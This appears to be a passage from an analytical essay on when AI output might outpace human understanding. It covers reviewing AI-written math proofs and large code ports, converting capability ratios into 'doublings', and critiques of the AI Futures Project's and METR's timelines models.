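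About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. These seventeen manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but they reflect only the problems people found in one day. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings. More than a month later, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run some of his recommended tests on many of the results.

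One referee spending two weeks on each of the 719 remaining manuscripts would need more than 27 years. Several hundred referees could finish within a month, but few people are qualified to judge each subject. New results also arrive in the meantime. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had about six weeks to study the manuscript before Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which lowers the bound to ½.

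The way researchers publish makes the backlog worse. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, describes Lean as a new kind of time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before they write an understandable explanation of it. At a meeting in London in late October, mathematicians complained that AI companies were publishing almost impenetrable papers and withholding details. AI companies could reduce this part of the problem by publishing more slowly and explaining more.

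Software developers have a similar problem with volume, though their material is usually easier to understand. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers whose output of code changes doubled. If reviewers work the same number of hours, they have half as much time for each change. In a more extreme case, the programmer Jarred Sumner ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, one person would need about 186 days to read that much code. Seventeen people sharing the work could read it in 11 days, so code can take one person too long to read without being too difficult for a human programmer to understand.

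People outside the AI companies know even less about how the models reach their results. OpenAI published shortened summaries of its model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, and it did not release the prompts. A model's written reasoning can help people follow its work, but it may leave out some of what the model computed. Anyone can check that a Lean proof is correct without knowing where it came from, but understanding the model matters more when people have to rely on the system itself. The AlphaZero study found individual concepts inside a network, but they explain its choices in selected positions and leave most of its play unexplained.

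### Which abilities people have lost

Chess and Go are too narrow to generalise from, because fixed rules limit the moves and decide who has won. Mathematics covers much more, but it has formal proof, a way to check answers that most subjects lack. People also posed the famous problems, so they knew what would count as an answer. They might not know this if an AI system worked on questions of its own.

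In the table, "observed" means people have lost the ability for a large share of the systems' output, and "partial" means they have lost it for some of the output or for a limited time. The software entries are based on only two cases, both mainly about volume.

| Domain | Predict | Explain | Check | Keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Partial | Partial | Not observed | Not observed |
| Go | Partial | Partial | Not observed | Not observed |
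| Mathematics | Partial | Partial | Partial | Observed |
| Software | Not observed | Not observed | Partial | Partial |

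## How many doublings a threshold would take

To put a date on a threshold of incomprehension, a forecaster needs to know how far away it is and how fast AI is approaching it. The distance is easiest to express as N, the number of times a capability measure has to double to get from its present level to the threshold:

N = log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to reach that number from 1. A threshold at 8 times the present level is 3 doublings away, one at 1,000 times is about 10 away, and one at a million times is about 20 away. The reviewer in the first section could check 100 times the system's initial output. That output doubled every year, so he fell behind after log₂(100), or about 6.6, years.

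Each tenfold increase in the threshold adds only 3.3 doublings, so a large error in the threshold causes only a modest error in N. A forecaster who sets the threshold a thousand times too low underestimates N by ten. Kendiukhov calculates that in the first stage of his model, where performance doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error about the human level moves the date by just under five years. Errors about the present level have the same effect, because N depends only on the ratio of the human level to the present level.

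### Yardsticks from chimpanzees to the universe

Nobody has measured where a threshold of incomprehension lies, but other large differences in capability give some idea of how many doublings it might take to reach one.

| Yardstick | Ratio | Doublings | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee to human | 3.1 | 1.6 | Neurons in the brain |
| Best chess player to best chess program | 100 | 6.6 | Odds in a game between them |
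| 16 hours to a working year | 125 | 7.0 | Time horizon |
| 16 hours to a 40-year career | 5,000 | 12.3 | Time horizon |
| 16 hours to a year of the world's labour | 450 billion | 38.7 | Time horizon |
| Kurzweil's millionfold | 10^6 | 19.9 | Human intelligence, with no stated unit |
| Kurzweil's billionfold | 10^9 | 29.9 | Computing capacity, compared with all human brains |
| Kurzweil's one-kilogram computer | 10^16 | 53.2 | Computing capacity, compared with all human brains |
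| Kurzweil's universe full of intelligence | 10^60 | 199.3 | Computing capacity, compared with all human brains |

The strongest argument for a threshold is the comparison with other animals. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion, so fewer than two doublings separate us from our closest relatives. But the number of neurons is a poor measure of understanding. An African elephant has about 257 billion, which is about three times the human count, just as ours is about three times the chimpanzee's, yet nobody supposes that elephants have ideas people can't understand. Most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement.

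The best chess programs are rated roughly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human. The gap is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a program's odds against Carlsen are about 100 to 1. Carlsen is ahead of a good club player by about the same margin, and the club player can follow Carlsen's explanations of his moves but couldn't have found the moves himself.

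The time-horizon rows start at 16 hours because METR considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and a world workforce of about 3.6 billion people works about 7 trillion hours a year. These rows measure how much work a system can complete in one task. People already complete projects that take a year and understand the results. Nobody could review a year of the whole world's labour because there would be too much of it, but people might still be able to follow every idea in it.

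According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity built in a single year would be a billion times that of all human brains, but he never explained why he chose a billion as the milestone rather than a million or a trillion. In 2024 he spoke of a millionfold expansion of intelligence by 2045. That is about ten doublings fewer, but the two figures are not comparable because the later one is about people whose minds have merged with machines.

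Kurzweil's last two yardsticks are physical limits. He put the limit for a one-kilogram computer at 10^42 operations a second, which he described as 10^16 times the capacity of all human brains. On the same basis, his figure of 10^90 for the universe would be 10^64 times that capacity, but he described it as 10^60 times. Correcting this 10,000-fold discrepancy would only raise N from 199 to 213.

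Kurzweil's computing yardsticks all measure hardware, and more hardware doesn't determine what anyone computes with it. They also start from the capacity of human brains, so counting from today's machines would give a different number of doublings.

We can directly calculate a threshold only for the failure to keep pace. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, one person can read about a million lines of code a year. A system that wrote 16 million lines a year would be four doublings past that threshold. Nobody has a comparable unit for explanation, so any value of N for that threshold is a guess about which capability measure corresponds to it.

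### From doublings to dates

To turn N into a date, a forecaster also has to know how long each doubling takes. Suppose the first takes four months, which is close to recent estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon. The table gives the number of months until 10, 20, 30 and 200 doublings under three assumptions about how long the later ones take.

| Doublings | Each takes 4 months | Each takes 10% less time than the last | 10% less each time, but at least 1 month |
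|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 | 80 | 35 | 37 |
| 30 | 120 | 38 | 47 |
| 200 | 800 | 40 | 217 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 40 | Never |

When each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, N doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^N) months. As N grows, the total approaches 40 months, where the curve has its limit. The 10 per cent reduction corresponds to a growth exponent of about 1.15. In the last column, doublings reach the one-month minimum after about 31 months and then continue at one a month, so the curve has no limit, as in Forethought's analysis of generation times.

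If two forecasters disagree about whether the threshold is a million or a billion times the present level, steady doublings put their dates 40 months apart. If the doublings shrink to a minimum of one month, the dates are ten months apart, and with no minimum they are only about three months apart. The exact level of a threshold therefore determines its date on a steady exponential but hardly affects it near a limit.

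The middle column gives absurd results for large numbers of doublings. A measure that had to double 200 times, roughly what it would take to reach Kurzweil's universe full of intelligence, would cross its threshold less than a tenth of a second before the limit.

On a curve with a limit, how quickly the doubling time shrinks matters much more than the threshold. If each doubling takes 8 per cent less time than the last instead of 10 per cent, the limit comes after 50 months instead of 40. Raising the threshold from a million to a billion adds only about a third of that ten-month delay.

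*Halfway to the Singularity* reports Kurzweil's forecast that a thousand dollars would buy about 10^16 operations a second in 2023 and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That requires 33 doublings in about 22 years, or one every eight months. By Kurzweil's own later data, the 2023 figure was about a hundred times too high. Making up the shortfall adds fewer than seven doublings, but to meet the same deadline, computing power per dollar would have to double every six and a half months, faster than he had predicted.

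*Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that computing might reach at most 10^19 operations a second per thousand dollars by 2045, and that 10^15 or 10^16 is much more likely. Even the optimistic figure implies a doubling only every 16 months. At that rate, computing would reach the level Kurzweil predicted for the mid-2040s around 2076.

Earlier data had seemed to support Kurzweil. In 2011 Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that the world's capacity to process information with machines grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. The doubling time therefore fell from about 16 months to 13 and then 12. A projection of this two-decade acceleration reaches Kurzweil's total for the mid-2040s, but the later price data suggest that computing hasn't kept up with it.

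### The horizon an automated coder would need

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has used doublings to predict when AI will take over programming. The first version of its forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Lifland and Jurkovic tried to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

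Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic AI model that could complete 15-minute tasks with 80 per cent success. Each then estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half, and Lifland's was ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, these are 250 and 20,000 hours, an 80-fold difference. But they are 10 and 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes.

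Much of Lifland's figure allows for the difference between METR's test and real work. He thought a horizon of six months would be enough if it were measured on real work and the best humans set the times. On an extended version of METR's tasks, timed as METR does it, he thought the same system would need a horizon of ten years. The difference in tasks and timing alone therefore accounts for a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings.

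Lifland was also very unsure, and his 80 per cent range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. He and Jurkovic put the current doubling time at 4.5 months and considered three assumptions about later doublings. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to steady doublings, 45 per cent to doublings that each take 10 per cent less time than the one before, and 10 per cent to doublings that each take 10 per cent more. The table applies these assumptions to the ends of his range.

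| Doublings | Horizon of one month (N = 9.4) | Horizon of 1,200 years (N = 23.2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 10% shorter | 28 months | 41 months | 13 months |
| Steady | 42 months | 104 months | About 5 years |
| Each 10% longer | 65 months | 365 months | 25 years |

The table includes only the time horizon. The full model also allowed for AI speeding up its own development and for the time needed to make a capable coder fast and cheap. Its median arrival year was 2027 for both forecasters. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, and his median moved to 2029.

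In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the one introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model links the time horizon to effective compute, or computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Its milestone is the automated coder, a system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, mainly because the forecasters changed how they calculate AI's contribution to AI research.

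AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how new evidence changes both N and the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes these forecasts with Lifland, had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80 per cent time horizon of three years. He cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each takes four months. He had also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which removes another 15 months over ten doublings. These and other changes moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

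One impressive system thus lowered Kokotajlo's threshold by two thirds. The threshold is also a poor proxy for a threshold of human understanding, because a company might prefer AI to its entire coding staff while its programmers could still understand every line the AI wrote.

### The dispute over shrinking doublings

In 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the original model. He mainly disputed the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. For later dates the formula does not give a length of time, and for 2030 it returns a complex number.

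Titotal considered a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which adds almost 36 doublings. If each took 4.5 months, they would delay a superhuman coder by more than 13 years. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months. A model whose forecast changes so little with such an enormous difference in starting ability needs strong evidence for its curve, and titotal thought Lifland and Jurkovic had very little.

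One of their reasons was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. A month has about 21 working days, so these steps are 4.4 doublings apart, and under the 10 per cent rule the later one takes 63 per cent as long as the earlier one. Titotal doubted this. An amateur who follows tutorials may manage a week's programming, but a year-long project usually needs somebody with years of experience. AI also has fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

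Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the past almost equally well. One went to infinity by 2030, while the other reached a time horizon of only a few months, so the data couldn't show which curve was right.

The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticism. Lifland and Jurkovic now acknowledge on their page that a programming error exaggerated the effect of AI on research before a superhuman coder arrives, which made their median about nine months too early. But in a reply in late 2025, the group defended shrinking doublings and said it should have given them more weight than Lifland's 45 per cent.

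The group argued that titotal's nanosecond example changes the starting horizon but keeps the first doubling time the same. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, they must be harder when it is shorter. A consistent curve would reach a doubling time of 4.5 months only at a horizon of 15 minutes. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. This answers the example well, but it doesn't show that doublings do get easier.

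The reply gave two arguments for faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. The first is that long projects depend mostly on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, whereas short tasks often depend on separate pieces of specialised knowledge. A system with the general skills for a six-month project can therefore probably use them for a year-long one. The second is that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches that level with a finite amount of effective compute, the time horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential.

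The argument for infinite horizons works only if success rates stay high on tasks of any length. METR measures whether a system succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. If a superhuman system fails more often on longer tasks, its success rate may eventually fall below 80 per cent, which would make its horizon finite. The argument also doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Lifland's intuition was that doublings would become substantially easier only once tasks took weeks or months, so he thought the 10 per cent rule was too aggressive at short horizons. He still used the same kind of curve in the new model, with doublings that shrink by a median of 8 per cent, because he had found nothing better that was as simple.

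The new model is still sensitive to this assumption. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa noted that the factor by which doublings get easier or harder could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this factor well.

### Measuring the help that AI gives

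METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a system needs human help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more human work to fix.

Kwa therefore left the time horizon out of his own model. He used the share of AI research and development that AI can automate, f, and linked it to effective compute:

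f ÷ (1 − f) = (effective compute ÷ E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the work, and v sets how quickly automation spreads after that. Kwa guessed that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. With those values, going from half the work to 99 per cent takes 10 to 28 doublings of effective compute. For January 2026 he assumed that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was doubling about every 3.2 months. If both rates stayed the same, those doublings would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

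Raising the threshold from 99 to 99.9 per cent automation adds 5 to 14 doublings, and no finite number is enough for 100 per cent. Kwa chose this form as a cautious assumption, and he also excluded time horizons that grow faster than exponentially. Even so, his median date for 99 per cent automation was in 2032. In most of his simulations, research output grew 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, which is 8 to 12 doublings. He spent only about 15 hours on the model and described its inputs as educated guesses, so it is better evidence that fast progress doesn't require a mathematical limit than it is for the date of 99 per cent automation.

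In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also moved away from time horizons. It acknowledged that the method has "huge weaknesses", including that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It now prefers to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially.

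In a simplified version, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. In the full model, an automated coder has an uplift of 32, but using that figure would add less than four months.

Because so few doublings remain, the present uplift becomes the larger source of error. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The table changes only the present uplift and keeps Kokotajlo's other estimates.

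| Present uplift | Remainder | Doublings to an uplift of 20 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.04 | 8.9 | 44 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.2 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.7 | 13 |

METR believed its study underestimated how much AI helps, because people who expected it to help them were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much it helps. Measuring AI's current benefit better would therefore improve this forecast more than defining an automated coder more precisely.

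The group also made a third forecast from the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Agreement between their methods is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

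### Scales on which nothing doubles

Counting doublings requires a ratio scale, one with a true zero, so that "twice as much" has a meaning. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit of length. A day at 20°C isn't twice as warm as one at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale doesn't mean no temperature, and the ratio changes when the same temperatures are given in Fahrenheit, as 68 and 50.

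Elo ratings have no true zero. Their predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change none of them. A program rated 5,700 would not be twice as good, in any useful sense, as a player rated 2,850. The yardstick for chess avoids this problem by converting the rating difference into odds, which do have a zero and double with every 120 points. But these odds describe results against a particular opponent, and nobody knows how they relate to how well that opponent understands the moves.

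The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score, has the same problem. For its August 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. At that rate, the score would double to 322 in just under 11 years. If Epoch had added 100 points to every score, the leading score would be 261 and would take more than 17 years to double, even though the AI systems would be the same.

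Forecasters can still use such an index if they link it to something countable. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points. It also reports that the leading company's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, or doubled about every 4.5 points. Revenue has a true zero, but a threshold in dollars would measure customers' spending rather than human understanding.

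Time horizons and coding uplift minus 1 have a true zero, so their doublings are meaningful, but a system that completes tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent. Kurzweil's millionfold increase in intelligence is the most doubtful case, because without a unit of intelligence nobody could tell whether it had happened.

Even among ratio scales, N depends on the choice of measure. When the side of a growing square doubles, its area doubles twice, so measuring area instead of side length gives twice as many doublings, each taking half as long. The square fills a room on the same date either way. A value of N is therefore informative only when given with the measure used and that measure's doubling time.

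### Twenty-five doublings of transistors

A measure can also double many times while the results people care about improve slowly. Harris's *Summary*, an account of Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis, uses transistor counts as an example. The most advanced circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, or 25 doublings. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent.

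In 2022, Neil Thompson and colleagues examined how exponential improvements in hardware had affected performance on five hard problems: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Harris reports that performance rose roughly linearly, so each doubling of computing power improved performance by about the same amount.

If each doubling of hardware adds one point to a score that starts at zero, the score is 25 after 25 doublings. Doubling the score to 50 takes another 25 hardware doublings, and doubling it again to 100 takes 50 more. If hardware doubles every two years, those two steps take 50 years and then 100. A forecaster who estimated that performance must double ten times to reach a threshold, but used the doubling time of hardware, would therefore predict a date that is far too early.

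The objection about scales that applies to Felten's chess ratings also applies to Thompson's finding. Progress comes from software as well as hardware, which is why Kwa and the AI Futures Project multiply hardware by software efficiency. Thompson's result is good evidence against measuring intelligence by transistor counts, but weaker evidence that intelligence itself grows slowly.

Productivity, the value of what workers produce in an hour, avoids some of these difficulties because it covers the whole economy and has a true zero. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, American productivity grew by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984 and by 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019, which amounts to fewer than two doublings in seventy years. At that pace, ten doublings would take nearly four centuries, compared with about 20 years at the pace of transistor counts.
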